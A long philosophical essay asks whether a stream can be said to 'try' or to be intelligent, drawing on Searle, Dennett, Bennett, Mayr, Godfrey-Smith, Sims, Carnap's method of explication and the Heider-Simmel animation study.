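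Hauser also thinks that talk about machines can be more or less figurative. "DOS recognized the print command" sounds like a plain report about an early PC operating system, while "DOS maliciously erased my files because it hates me" does not, perhaps because DOS behaves very much as if it recognised commands and hardly at all as if it hated anyone. We already use such differences in behaviour to decide what to say about people and animals, and Hauser argues that they are enough to keep us from attributing minds to everything.

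This supports the case for water less than the case for computers. Hauser accepts that people who describe water as ingeniously seeking the easiest way down think they are speaking figuratively. Water does act in the weak sense, for example when it floods a cellar. But the wind also acts in that sense when it uproots a tree, and nobody needs to say that it was *trying* to.

Hauser calls something a full-blooded act only if we can explain what happened as the agent's aim. Suppose a printer stands to the east of a computer. When the computer starts the printer, it also sends electric signals east, but only starting the printer counts as its aim, because if someone moved the printer to the west, the computer would still start it.

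Water seems to pass the same test. Suppose a lake's lowest pass is on its eastern side. The water leaves by that pass, but if a landslide made a western pass the lowest, the water would leave by the west. We could therefore say that its aim is to leave by the lowest pass and that going east is a side effect. Searle's stone passes too. If someone drops it over a well, it falls down and into the well, but if the well were somewhere else, the stone would still fall down. A test that relies only on what would happen in other circumstances would again count nearly everything as having an aim.

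Hauser distinguishes the computer by its program, which depends on its internal state, such as which diskette is in the drive. With a different diskette, the same machine does something else. We could make no comparable change inside the water to give it a different end. So if requiring a program is what keeps everything from counting, water doesn't count.

Hauser's view is also hard to use in defense of the broad notion, because he concludes that robots have some mental properties. The philosopher Keith Gunderson replied that such machines do act but lack the mental properties their acts suggest, which would mean that acting doesn't require a mind. In *Propositional Actitudes* (1994), Hauser answered that the machines' performances give us a good initial reason to credit them with mental properties, and that appeals to consciousness are too contested to outweigh it. A defender of the broad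 notion needs Gunderson's view. If Hauser is right that anything capable of full-blooded action has some mental properties, premise 3 is true of such action, and anyone who says water acts in this sense must also say that it has a mind.

### Lightning and the lectern

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, offers a different way to keep everything from counting, which is to ask whether treating a thing as an agent helps us predict what it does. To take the intentional stance, we assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. We could instead take the physical stance and use the laws of physics, or take the design stance and assume that the thing will work as designed. The design stance lets us predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven, without knowing what is inside it.

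The intentional stance works best with people, but Dennett finds that it works surprisingly widely. Where spring storms come late, he advises planting apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. An electrician told him that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground" but sometimes settles for second best, so the way to protect a water pump is to give the lightning a better and more obvious path. Someone who digs a ditch to keep rainwater out of a cellar could reason the same way.

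Dennett saw that this might make everything count. His example is the lectern in his lecture room, which behaves as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. From this we can correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett answers that we already knew it wouldn't and made up the belief and the desire to fit, so they don't help us predict anything new. This replies directly to premise 4. In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett (1993) complains that Searle's argument from absurdity is a version of one that Dennett had composed and answered a dozen years earlier.

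This strategy works better for water than for the lectern, because treating water as wanting to get down does predict leaks. But it also predicts that water will climb out of hollows, so we would have to add that water knows only the ground beside it and cares only about its next move. These additions come from watching water or knowing some physics, so as the description gets more accurate, it becomes more like the description of the lectern. Dennett also reserves the term "intentional system" for things whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously", whereas for water it yields roughly the same prediction each time.

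The defender may object that physics can miss real patterns. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move during an order for 500 shares in General Motors. But unless they see the broker as someone who wants to buy shares, they won't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Martians who tracked every molecule in a lake could likewise miss that countless other molecular paths would have ended with the lake spilling over the same pass. To see this pattern, which is also real, they would need only the hydrological ideas of a water level and a lowest pass. The broker's pattern, by contrast, is visible only from the intentional stance, according to Dennett.

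Dennett's thermostat shows what water would have to be like to be a better candidate for trying. An ordinary thermostat behaves as if it had a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on. But little about the device ties these beliefs to rooms or boilers. With a different sensor and switch, the same device could control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train.

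Suppose someone gives the thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December will be chilly. It also learns to choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do without internal changes, until it seems right to say that it has beliefs about heat and this room. Dennett insists that there is no magic moment at which this becomes true.

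A lake would be at the very bottom of this scale, if it belongs on it at all. Its level controls the outflow, but with a float on the surface, the level could just as well ring a bell or switch on a boiler. If someone pumped the water into another valley, it would take a different path but respond in the same way. It is also hard to imagine a first improvement that would make the water itself more like an agent, since adding a sensor or a valve would do so only for the combined system.

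### One goal and many mechanisms

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett largely agrees with Dennett but thinks a simple thermostat should not count as having thoughts and wants. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he proposes a "unity condition", under which a system genuinely has thoughts and wants only if a single goal explains a group of its actions that no single mechanical rule covers.

The switch in a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. This one rule covers everything that we might explain by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 68, so Bennett rejects the talk of wanting as false. An animal that hunts rabbits, by contrast, runs, digs, climbs or keeps still in response to many kinds of sights, sounds and smells. No one mechanism covers all of this behavior, but we can explain it by saying that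 the animal does what it thinks will get it food. We can also predict from this that the animal will go after a particular rabbit somehow, which would be hard to predict from physiology.

On this view, a chameleon would not have a goal if a single mechanism linked the position of a fly to the movement of its tongue. Bennett thinks we would say of such a chameleon, "Oh, so that's all it was!" The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objects that a creature shouldn't lose its intentions just because it has only one way of catching flies. Bennett replies that if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, there is no strong intuition that thoughts and wants are involved.

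Flowing water obeys the same laws of motion everywhere, so it fails the condition much as the thermostat does. The defender could point out that water also seeps through soil, drips from cave roofs and creeps down valleys as glacier ice. These processes differ in detail, but "getting lower" seems to unite them.

But these cases share more than the goal of getting lower. In each, the water's weight pulls it down and whatever is in the way yields or lets it through. Physics also explains why water sometimes goes up, as when it evaporates or rises through the fine pores of soil. If we explained water's movement by a goal of getting lower, we would have to treat these as lapses.

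Bennett makes the defender's position worse by adding that a goal explains a creature's behaviour only if it is no coincidence that the creature's mechanisms serve that goal. Suppose Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and they happen to be the only cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. Joe hates all the cities he knows with wards, but this doesn't explain why he hates Detroit or give us reason to expect him to hate the next such city. Similarly, if a creature contained many mechanisms that all got it food by pure chance, the goal of getting food would not explain its behaviour. The match between mechanisms and goal is no coincidence if, for instance, evolution or a designer gave the creature those mechanisms *because* they get food, or if the creature keeps whatever it finds to work.

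Water seeps into soil because soil has pores, not because seeping gets it lower. If gravity connects seeping with flowing and dripping, it gives a single physical explanation for all three, and we don't need to add a goal of getting lower. If nothing connects them, their common direction is a coincidence, and a goal doesn't explain it.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, recommends the unity condition to Dennett as a way to avoid attributing thoughts and wants to thermostats. Things can meet the condition to different degrees, though Bennett notes that some don't meet it at all. A defender of the broad notion may reject the condition, since Bennett offers it as a test for thoughts and wants, which the broad notion doesn't require. But the defender still faces Bennett's challenge to say what talk of goals adds to physical explanations, which are deeper and more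 precise.

### Is there anything between a mind and a metaphor?

In a 1993 review, Dennett accuses Searle of leaving no room for intermediate cases. Searle describes consciousness as a switch that is either on or off, although it can be brighter or dimmer once it is on. He also holds that no state is mental unless it could in principle become conscious. Dennett imagines researchers who find that one state of a spider's nervous system represents where the fly is, another the best route to it, and a third the second-best route. For Searle, their description is literally true if the spider is conscious and at best a metaphor if it isn't. But he admits he has no idea whether fleas or crabs are conscious, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they had made a discovery or a mistake.

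Searle could reply, as he does in the book, that marginal cases don't abolish a distinction. We can be unsure about a flea and still be sure about a person or a stone. This is a good answer to anyone who argues from unclear cases that there is no difference, but it doesn't address Dennett's complaint that something might really be *in between*.

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, proposes replacing explanations that appeal to inaccessible mental states with two others. One describes the physical mechanism that causes the behaviour, and the other describes the role the behaviour plays in the organism's life. He compares this to how evolutionary biology replaced older explanations that attributed a mind to nature. The researchers could then report which nerve cells steer the spider and add that this steering gets it fed, without deciding whether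 the spider is conscious.

However, this answer relies on functions, and Searle thinks that functions are observer-relative too. In his view, the heart has causes and effects, and we call some of those effects its function because we care about them. Dennett points out that, on this view, an aeroplane's wings are really for flying, because engineers designed them for it, but an eagle's are not. A biologist who says that an eagle's wings are adaptations for flight would then be no closer to the truth than one who says that they are racks for displaying feathers, which is very hard to believe.

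If eagles' wings really are for flying, then a thing can literally have a purpose without having a mind. *Naturalizing intentionality* gives two more examples: the stomach's purpose is to digest food, and the blink reflex's purpose is to keep sand out of the eye. These purposes can go unfulfilled, but they are neither mental nor derived from anything mental, and a stomach isn't about anything. Searle treated the "intelligent" gut as a clear case of mere as-if description. He may be right that the gut doesn't decide anything but wrong to conclude that it has no purpose of its own.

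A non-mentalistic notion of trying fits things like stomachs, but it isn't clear that it fits water. Stomachs exist today because earlier stomachs digested food, but the reason water runs downhill is not that doing so helped earlier water survive. The notion fits even Searle's thirsty lawn better than it fits the stream, since grass dies without water. Searle groups the lawn, the thermostat, the stone and the stream together because none of them has a mind, but they differ in other ways that matter to whether something has an end.

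### Which premises survive

Panpsychists would reject premise 5, that not everything has a mind, but water's behaviour gives us no reason to agree with them. Premise 4, that everything behaves as if it were trying, is true only if we may invent an aim to suit each thing. If "behaves as if it were trying" means that treating a thing as an agent improves our predictions, the lectern doesn't behave that way. Water does, to a small extent, so a weak form of premise 1 is true. Premise 2 is too permissive, since even the broad notion requires a drive and persistence, not just a resemblance to trying. Premise 3 may well be true of trying in the ordinary sense, but it is false of trying in the broad sense.

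Searle therefore doesn't show that the broad notion gives water a mind. But its defender still has to explain why the notion covers water and not most other things. Requiring a program, a history of selection or a goal that unites many mechanisms would exclude most other things, but it would also exclude water, which has none of these. Dennett's test of prediction is more favorable to water, but water does only slightly better on it than the lectern.

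## Proto-intelligence and other cautious labels

Someone who thinks water is a slightly better candidate for intelligence than a lectern, but still not intelligent, may want a word in between. "Proto-intelligence" is an obvious choice, but it has no established definition, and writers on simple systems mostly use other terms. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, describes "proto-cognitive" processes in bacteria. *Slime mould* (2017) argues that the mould has "minimal cognition" and isn't just living electronics, and the web essay *slime mold consciousness* (2024) quotes a claim that it shows "a primitive intelligence". Hochberg goes further and attributes a "bare-bones" form of intelligence to physical systems.

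It can be hard to tell what these modest-sounding labels mean. Lee notes in *What is cognitive about plant cognition* that after several decades, cognitive science still has no consensus on what cognition is. This makes it difficult to say what a creature with only "minimal" cognition lacks.

### Three meanings of "proto"

The prefix "proto-" can have at least three meanings. It can mean a historical forerunner, as the feathered arms of dinosaurs that couldn't fly were to wings. It can mean a component of an ability, as a bird's chest muscles are of its ability to fly. It can also mean a low degree of the ability itself, as in a hen that flutters over a fence. Something can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. Chest muscles can't fly even slightly by themselves, and the hen isn't a forerunner of better fliers, since its wild ancestors flew better than it does.

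If "proto-intelligence" means a forerunner, intelligence must have developed from it. Streams flowed downhill long before animals existed, but animals did not develop from streams. Hochberg mentions a hypothesis that certain physical and chemical systems created the conditions for life. Water has a part in that history, but its downhill flow has little to do with it. Godfrey-Smith explains that inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and that the cell works by nudging the resulting random motion in useful directions. Life built on this motion of water molecules, which occurs whether or not the water is flowing downhill.

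Water has a better claim to having components of intelligence. On the broad notion, drive and persistence are parts of trying, and trying is part of intelligence, so water would have some of the parts. People also contain processes that run downhill in the physicist's sense. When a nerve cell fires, for example, sodium ions rush into it because that lowers their energy. But the same tendency cools soup and empties baths, so saying that intelligence contains it is true but doesn't help explain how intelligence works.

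Finally, "proto-intelligence" could mean a very low degree of intelligence. This requires a scale that includes both streams and people. Hochberg offers one based on reducing uncertainty, with physical systems at the bottom because they don't make goals, actively choose among paths, or check and correct errors. The main physical example is a crystal, in which scattered atoms settle into a regular lattice. By that standard, ice is a clearer case than a stream, because running downhill doesn't put water molecules in order.

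It is also unclear that the scale would keep water at the bottom. Hochberg's general formula for intelligence is

I = U(α + βA).

U is the share of the available uncertainty that a system resolves on its way to the goal, A is how good its route is compared with the best one, and the weights α and β add up to 1. A is meant to capture planning, but it measures only the route, not how the system came to take it. For example, a lake might overflow through any of three passes. If we count its overflow through one of them as fully resolving the uncertainty, and define the best route as the one whose highest point is lowest, then U and A are both 1, so I = α + β = 1, the maximum. A further formula adjusts the score for the difficulty of the goal, but it requires an estimate of the system's expected ability, which is hard to make for a lake.

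In any of its meanings, a "proto" label is informative only if the person using it can say what we have to add to get the full capacity, and why the addition builds on what was already there. The feathered arm meets this condition because it needed a larger surface and stronger muscles, and these produced lift because the arm already pushed against the air. Calling a boulder a proto-statue would be uninformative, because its likeness to a statue would come entirely from the sculptor, who could have carved a different boulder.

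### Ends reached by law and ends reached by program

Mayr's vocabulary has no middle category. He took the word "teleonomic" from the biologist Colin Pittendrigh and narrowed it. *The Teleological Program* (Vitale, 2021) quotes his 1992 definition, which says a teleonomic process "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". Mayr avoided "purpose" and "intention" when writing about plants and animals because those words bring in human psychology, so the definition is meant to be non-mentalistic.

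*Teleology* (Hulswit 1996) contrasts teleonomic processes with teleomatic ones, which reach an end passively, through natural laws. Teleomatic processes stop when some potential runs out, as when a hot piece of iron cools, or when something external stops them, as when a falling stone hits the ground. A river can stop in either way. Water that reaches the sea has no more height to lose, while water in a closed hollow has met an obstacle. Mayr thought that teleomatic processes only seem goal-directed and differ entirely in nature from teleonomic ones, so in his view a river's flow is neither a forerunner of goal-directedness nor a low degree of it.

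Hulswit doubts that there is a sharp line between processes guided by a program and processes that only follow laws of nature. Mayr provisionally defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a given end. But laws of nature also make things behave in definite ways, and Mayr himself held that teleonomic (program-guided) processes are strictly causal and mechanistic. A program therefore seems to work as automatically as gravity does.

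Water still differs from a computer running a chess program. If someone erases the program, the computer obeys the same laws of physics as before but no longer plays for checkmate, whereas nobody can erase gravity from a stream. The riverbed is harder for Mayr to exclude as a program, because earlier floods arranged it, it controls where the water goes, and a bulldozer could erase it. Only the phrase "coded or prearranged information" could rule it out, and Hulswit complains that the phrase's meaning is not at all obvious.

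Hulswit prefers the view of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that all natural processes are directed at ends to some degree. For Peirce, an end is a general type of result that a process tends to bring about, possibly by different routes. A hunter aims a little ahead of a flying bird, but if the bird turns after the shot, the bullet won't follow it. General laws still govern the bullet's motion, though, and Peirce wrote that the law of gravity "might without falsity be conceived as a final cause".

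Peirce also suggested the word "finious", in case "teleological" was too strong, for processes that tend irreversibly toward a final state, as when a gas spreads through a room. "Finious" suits water quite well, because water gets downhill by many routes and doesn't run back up by itself. The word also doesn't imply that water is on its way to becoming intelligent. But it applies equally to cooling iron, so it doesn't capture anything special about how water gets downhill.

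### Cells that sense and prepare

Godfrey-Smith counts a process as proto-cognitive if it lets a system sense events and respond in a way that helps keep it alive. A bacterium does this when it switches genes on or off to suit the chemicals around it. Even *Mycoplasma*, among the simplest known organisms, adjust their metabolism to outside events. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it doesn't control its own boundary or maintain a metabolism.

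This label passes the test for a "proto" label because Godfrey-Smith can say what nervous systems added. Cells in plants and sponges affect one another's electrical properties, although these organisms have no neurons. Neurons make this kind of influence faster and more precise, because their long projections let one cell affect a particular distant cell without affecting all the cells on the way.

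Some philosophers find even this too generous. In 2018, Fred Adams argued that biologists who attribute cognition to bacteria and plants are using the word for something else. He holds that cognition requires states with conceptual content, which can be true or false. A person who feels a room getting warmer is also sensing that the air molecules are moving faster on average, since that is what warming is. But the person can *think* the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Adams holds that bacteria only sense and then give a hardwired response.

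In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims answers that cognitive scientists study much more than conceptual thought. They have found, for instance, that a baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it stays in a steady position in view, which requires no concepts. Sims agrees with Adams that cognition requires intentionality, or being about something, but argues that intentionality ranges from weak to strong.

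At the weak end, an organism prepares for something it has not yet met. If it has learned through evolution or experience that B regularly follows A, it gets ready for B when it detects A. For example, some wild yeasts prefer glucose but start to make what they need to digest another sugar, galactose, as glucose becomes scarcer, up to 3.8 hours before it runs out. This uses energy now but helps them survive later. It can be a mistake if the glucose dips slightly but remains plentiful. At the strong end, people form beliefs and plans about the coming months and years, and can think about them without acting.

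Sims excludes the Moon from the continuum because it has no internal conditions to maintain and has learned nothing, even though it slows down as it approaches the farthest point of its orbit, as if it expected to turn back. Reflexes don't count either, even in living things, because they only react to what is already happening. The reply to the charge that the continuum is too permissive is that much of what organisms do isn't cognitive, even if every organism has some cognition.

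Sims also explains why strong intentionality builds on weak. Organisms came to anticipate more distant events by adding slower levels of control to faster ones, and the slower levels still depend on the faster. This explanation is plausible, but how far ahead a system anticipates can't be the only measure of its place on the continuum. A chess player with five minutes left on the clock may think only about those five minutes, while the yeast prepares for something hours away. Sims accepts that a complete account would need other measures, such as whether a system can combine its representations into new ones.

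### What someone could add to a stream

Memory is the most promising feature to add to water to bring it closer to intelligence, because running water already carves channels that steer later flow. Erosion even reinforces a kind of success, since an overflowing lake deepens the pass it drains through and leaves the other passes as they were.

A slime mould leaves a trail of secretions that discourages it from exploring the same ground twice. According to *slime mold consciousness*, the trail also helps the mould get out of a U-shaped trap. Flowing water has no equivalent, because a channel makes later water follow the same path as earlier water, whether it leads to the sea or to a desert. *Material-Based Intelligence* (2025) also requires that an intelligent material encode goals and "robust, replicable memory mechanisms" in its own dynamics. A channel can last for thousands of years, but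 nothing copies it to another hillside, and it doesn't encode a goal.

Sensing at a distance would be harder to build on what water does. Distant events can affect a river, as when a wave travels back upstream from a dam. But Godfrey-Smith points out that cells that signal to one another do more than affect one another. They have specialised ways of producing and receiving signals, which a river lacks. Engineers could add a gauge downstream and a gate at a fork, but they, like the sculptor, would be supplying everything that set the system apart from an ordinary river.

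A raindrop has a boundary, and surface tension restores its shape when something disturbs it. A cell does more, making its own membrane and controlling what passes through. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* uses this kind of upkeep to distinguish behaviour from mere motion. A feather in the wind "moves but does not behave", because it does nothing to stay in the air and being there doesn't help maintain it. The paper concludes that even self-propelled oil droplets, which can follow chemicals and avoid obstacles, don't show the essential features of cognition.

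Running downhill helps keep the channel open but doesn't maintain the water, so a river together with its bed comes closer to maintaining itself than the water alone. But the bed isn't a boundary that the river makes from materials it takes in, and a river doesn't change course in order to keep its bed.

The last candidate is a model of outcomes, which can be very simple, as the yeast shows. The yeast's response to falling glucose exists because glucose usually does run out after it falls. Nothing similar explains why a lake rises behind its rim, although storing water now and spilling it later may look like preparation. The lake rises the same way in a basin too dry for it ever to spill. Water can be part of a model, since engineers have built computers that calculate with flowing water. In those machines, however, the flow represents something because of how the tanks and pipes are arranged,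 and an electric circuit can do the same job.

### The same problem with consciousness

"Proto-consciousness" raises the same questions in the philosophy of mind. The word usually refers to a property of simple things that isn't yet experience but gives rise to it. Panpsychists go further and attribute a mental character to all matter. Biopsychists attribute experience only to living things. The paper *could all life be sentient* (2025) examines this view through the question of what minimal organisation makes something alive.

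Godfrey-Smith sets out a simple argument for biopsychism. If experience is what cognition feels like from the inside, and bacteria have a minimal kind of cognition, then bacteria have a minimal kind of experience. Biopsychism would exclude rocks and thermostats, and streams too. Godfrey-Smith neither adopts nor dismisses the view. One difficulty with all such views is conceiving of the difference between no experience and "a minimal but nonzero scrap of it".

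Whether early animals had proto-consciousness depends partly on what we mean by "proto". Godfrey-Smith suggests that simple feelings such as pain and thirst may have come first, and that more complex brains later transformed them. If so, those animals already had some degree of experience. Others think experience arrived late, along with abilities such as building an internal model of the world. In that case, earlier sensing was at most a forerunner or a component of experience.

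It is easier to say what a proto-intelligent thing lacks than what a proto-conscious thing lacks, because we can observe intelligence in what a thing can do. Researchers can disable a bacterium's receptors and see whether it still finds food, but no such experiment directly shows whether it feels anything. Someone who calls water proto-intelligent therefore can't use the difficulty of the subject as an excuse for not saying what water lacks.

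### Too grand or too timid

Many people will object that "proto" ranks rivers at the bottom of a scale with people at the top. Hochberg denies that the classes of systems differ in value or performance, but still arranges them from physical systems up to humans. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* avoids the label "minimal cognition", partly because the label implies that some other cognition is "fully-fledged". The paper also questions whether any organism's cognition is simple, since a bacterium's network for detecting chemicals has about 8,000 receptors. Evolution doesn't always increase complexity, either. Godfrey-Smith notes that *Mycoplasma* evolved from more complex ancestors, becoming simpler as parasites.

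The opposite complaint is that the label is too cautious. If two things differ only in degree, the lesser one doesn't need a different name. We call a lukewarm bath slightly warm rather than proto-warm. Sims takes this approach to cells, holding that weak intentionality is still intentionality and that behaviour driven by it is cognitive. A defender of the broad notion can likewise say that a stream is very slightly intelligent, and that adding "proto" only makes the claim less embarrassing.

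This complaint is fair if a single scale connects the cases, as one may connect yeast and people. It is weaker for water, because the scales that include water also include nearly everything else. The worry about a ladder is more serious for water, because "proto-intelligence" suggests that water has the beginnings of something that could develop, yet a large river is no closer to intelligence than a small one.

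### Four cases

Water is the easiest of the four cases to classify, since all these vocabularies either rank it lowest or exclude it. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects errors, which Hochberg says natural physical systems can't do. But it doesn't do this to keep itself alive, and it reacts only to the present temperature.

The slime mould qualifies under every vocabulary. In Times Higher Education, researchers who had tested it in a maze asked whether it was intelligent. They suggested that a physical process has a function only once someone ascribes a purpose to it. Godfrey-Smith and Sims can reply that the mould needs food whatever purposes anyone ascribes to it. Sims also cites evidence that it anticipates regular changes in dryness.

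These labels differ in whether they cover a chess program. Hulswit reports that Mayr found teleonomic processes only in living nature but also counted computer programs among the programs that guide them. A passage in the mailing-list archive *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), apparently by Mayr, supports including the chess program, since it states that actions based on an organism's genetic code are no more purposive than those of a suitably programmed computer. Hochberg uses chess to illustrate both solving and planning. Sims, however, excludes even a robot cell that learns to anticipate events. The cell might be programmed to stay at the right temperature and still "starve" because it never looked for energy, so the temperature isn't a goal for the whole system. A chess program has even less at stake, because losing doesn't affect how well it runs.

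| Vocabulary | Water | Thermostat | Slime mould | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayr's terms | Teleomatic: natural law alone | Teleonomic, if its setting counts as a program | Teleonomic: genetic program | Teleonomic: computer program |
| Godfrey-Smith's proto-cognition | No: doesn't sense or maintain itself | No: senses, but not to stay alive | Yes: senses food and moves towards it | No: computes without a metabolism |
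| Sims's continuum | Not on it: nothing to maintain, nothing learned | Not on it: only reacts | Weak: prepares for dry periods | Not on it: calculates ahead, but has no needs |
| Hochberg's scale | Bare-bones at most | Above water: corrects errors | Above water: solves problems | Above water: solves and plans, but only in chess |
| Proto-intelligence, if the label must be informative | No: the additions don't build on its flow | Arguably: more complex controllers still use feedback | Yes, unless it is already intelligent | Arguably a component: planners also compare possible moves |

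A scale from rivers to people would need a place for the chess program, but the program belongs on that scale under only some of these vocabularies.

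## What the broad definition costs, and what it buys

People who disagree about whether a stream or a chess program is intelligent may know all the same facts and disagree only about how to use the word. The broad definition is a proposal to use "trying" and "intelligence" in a new way, so we can ask whether adopting it would be worthwhile. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a way to judge such proposals in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), because scholars were having similar trouble with the word "probability".

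### Carnap's four tests

Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to be used in its place, exact, fruitful (mainly, useful for stating general laws), and as simple as the other three criteria allow. These are all matters of degree, and a new concept that meets them well is more useful than its rivals for some purpose, but not more correct.

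Carnap's example was the word "fish". Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, explains that the word once covered sea creatures in general, including whales, dolphins and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called "Piscis", that excludes these mammals but still includes herring and cod. The narrower concept lets zoologists say much more that is true of everything it covers. For example, fish in the narrow sense have gills, whereas some sea animals have to come up for air.

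The broad notion does worse than this on similarity, and not only because it counts streams and marbles as trying. We use "try" largely to separate what people attempt from what merely happens to them, and the broad notion misclassifies some of these cases. Suppose a skier loses control at the top of an icy slope, slides down, bounces off a snowbank and keeps sliding. Gravity supplies a drive towards the bottom, and the skier returns to that course after a disturbance, so on the broad notion this skier is trying to reach the bottom just as much as one who is racing there. The broad notion also leaves out some real attempts. Someone who turns a door handle once, finds the door locked and goes home has tried to get in, but the broad notion doesn't count this as trying because they didn't persist.

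A defender of the broad definition could say that the sliding skier, as a heavy object, is trying to get down the hill and, as a person, is trying to stop. That is consistent, but we would then need another word for what only the person is doing.

The broad notion is less exact than its short definition suggests, because "drive" means a loss of mechanical energy in a stream and something quite different in a hungry dog. Chen warns against this kind of ambiguity in definitions meant to cover both people and machines. For example, we can "add more memory" to a computer but not to a person, so a definition of intelligence that relied on memory would mean different things in the two cases. A defender of the broad notion could make it more exact by choosing one of the published measures of goal-directedness, but the scores depend heavily on the choice of null model.

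It is also hard to find laws that hold for everything that tries in the broad sense. Such things return to their course after some disturbances, but that is already part of the definition. The broad definition of intelligence has been more fruitful. Researchers have put wolves, slime moulds and oil droplets in front of barriers or in mazes and learned from the differences in how they got through. But the researchers didn't need to call water intelligent to do this, and their findings mostly show how water differs from the other cases.

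Of the four tests, the broad notion does best on simplicity, because it needs only a drive, persistence and a way past an obstacle. But Carnap used simplicity to choose between concepts that already did well on the other three tests, so simplicity can't make up for the problems with the skier.

Peter Strawson objected to Carnap's whole method, writing that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one is merely "to change the subject" and leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. Someone who wonders whether the stream is really trying may feel the same about being given a definition. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once stated precisely. For water, this reply is half right. The broad definition does resolve the puzzle about how something mindless could have a drive, but people who ask whether the stream is trying often want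 to know whether it has a mind, and that question is already clear.

Carnap's work on probability suggests a better approach. He found that people used the word both for how strongly evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run. Chen reports that Carnap thought no broader concept covered both. Carnap therefore kept them apart as "probability₁" and "probability₂". We could similarly use "trying₁" for making an attempt, as people do, and "trying₂" for drive and persistence. The hillside stream would then be trying₂, and we could keep the ordinary word.

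### From trying to being wronged

The main danger of the broad notion is that people will adopt its definition of "try" and keep drawing the conclusions that the ordinary word supports. The following argument does this:

1. The stream tries to reach the valley.
2. Whatever tries to reach something wants it.
3. Whatever wants something can be wronged.

It follows that someone can wrong the stream, perhaps by damming it. Wronging something means treating it unjustly, which is more than damaging it. If someone smashes a window, for example, the window is damaged, but the person wronged is its owner.

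The argument seems to work because each step is plausible on some reading of "tries", but it needs the same reading throughout. On the broad reading, the stream does try to reach the valley, or at least lower ground. On the ordinary reading, people who try to reach something usually want it, although Holguín and Lederman argue that they needn't. If the stream tries only in the broad sense, it meets every condition for trying without wanting anything, so the step from trying to wanting fails.

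A defender of the conclusion could also redefine "wants" so that having a drive towards something counts as wanting it. This makes the second step work but the third implausible, because a stretched rubber band would then want to shorten, and holding it stretched doesn't wrong it.

| Sense of "tries" | Sense of "wants" | Where the argument fails for water |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | We have no good reason to think that the stream tries |
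| Broad | Ordinary | The stream can try without wanting anything |
| Broad | Broad | Something can want in this sense without being open to wrongs |

Carnap found the same kind of mistake in scientific reasoning. When scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, they may mean that it makes the hypothesis probable or only *more* probable than before. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 10 to 30 per cent confirms it only in the second sense. In 1945 Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this absurd result comes from combining assumptions about one sense of "confirms" with assumptions about the other. If "trying" has its broad sense, Searle's conclusion that everything would have a mind depends on a similar shift between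 senses.

The argument about dams is easy to see through, but people also draw smaller conclusions from "try" without noticing. Suppose Anna tried to flood her neighbour's cellar. If we then hear that a stream tried to flood it, in the broad sense, we can no longer draw these conclusions:

- Anna probably believed that something she did, such as leaving a hose running, might flood the cellar. The stream needn't have any beliefs about hoses or cellars.
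- Anna is to blame even if the cellar stayed dry, unless she has an excuse, and a court might punish her for the attempt. A stream that stops at the doorstep has nothing to answer for.
- Anna has interests of her own, so her neighbour can't do just anything to stop her. The neighbour may owe something to people and fish downstream before diverting the stream, but we have no reason to think that anyone owes anything to the stream.
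- Anna may come back with a bigger hose, hide what she is doing, or give up if her neighbour apologises. The stream may come back in the next storm, but it will take whatever route the ground and the water level then allow, and an apology won't help.

If the stream tends to resume its course after a disturbance, we can still expect it to return after someone bails out the cellar. But whether it will enter by another route depends on the ground, not on how hard it "tried" last time.

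If the broad sense *replaced* the ordinary one, we would lose the same conclusions about Anna. "Anna tried to flood the cellar" would be true if she slipped on wet steps and kept sliding into an open valve, as long as the valve counted as her end. Prosecutors would need a new word for what "try" used to mean. We would avoid this problem if we kept both senses, speakers made clear which they meant, and listeners could keep them apart.

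### What listeners add

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a silent film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. All 33 also reported that the large triangle tried to get out when it was shut inside the rectangle.

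A second group of 36 students were told to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, bad-tempered or something similar. Half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse, and all but two still saw human actions.

Newer films have produced the same result. For *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, researchers made 32 coloured videos of moving shapes and showed them to 66 people, who again described social events without being asked to. The videos last only 13 to 23 seconds, according to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*.

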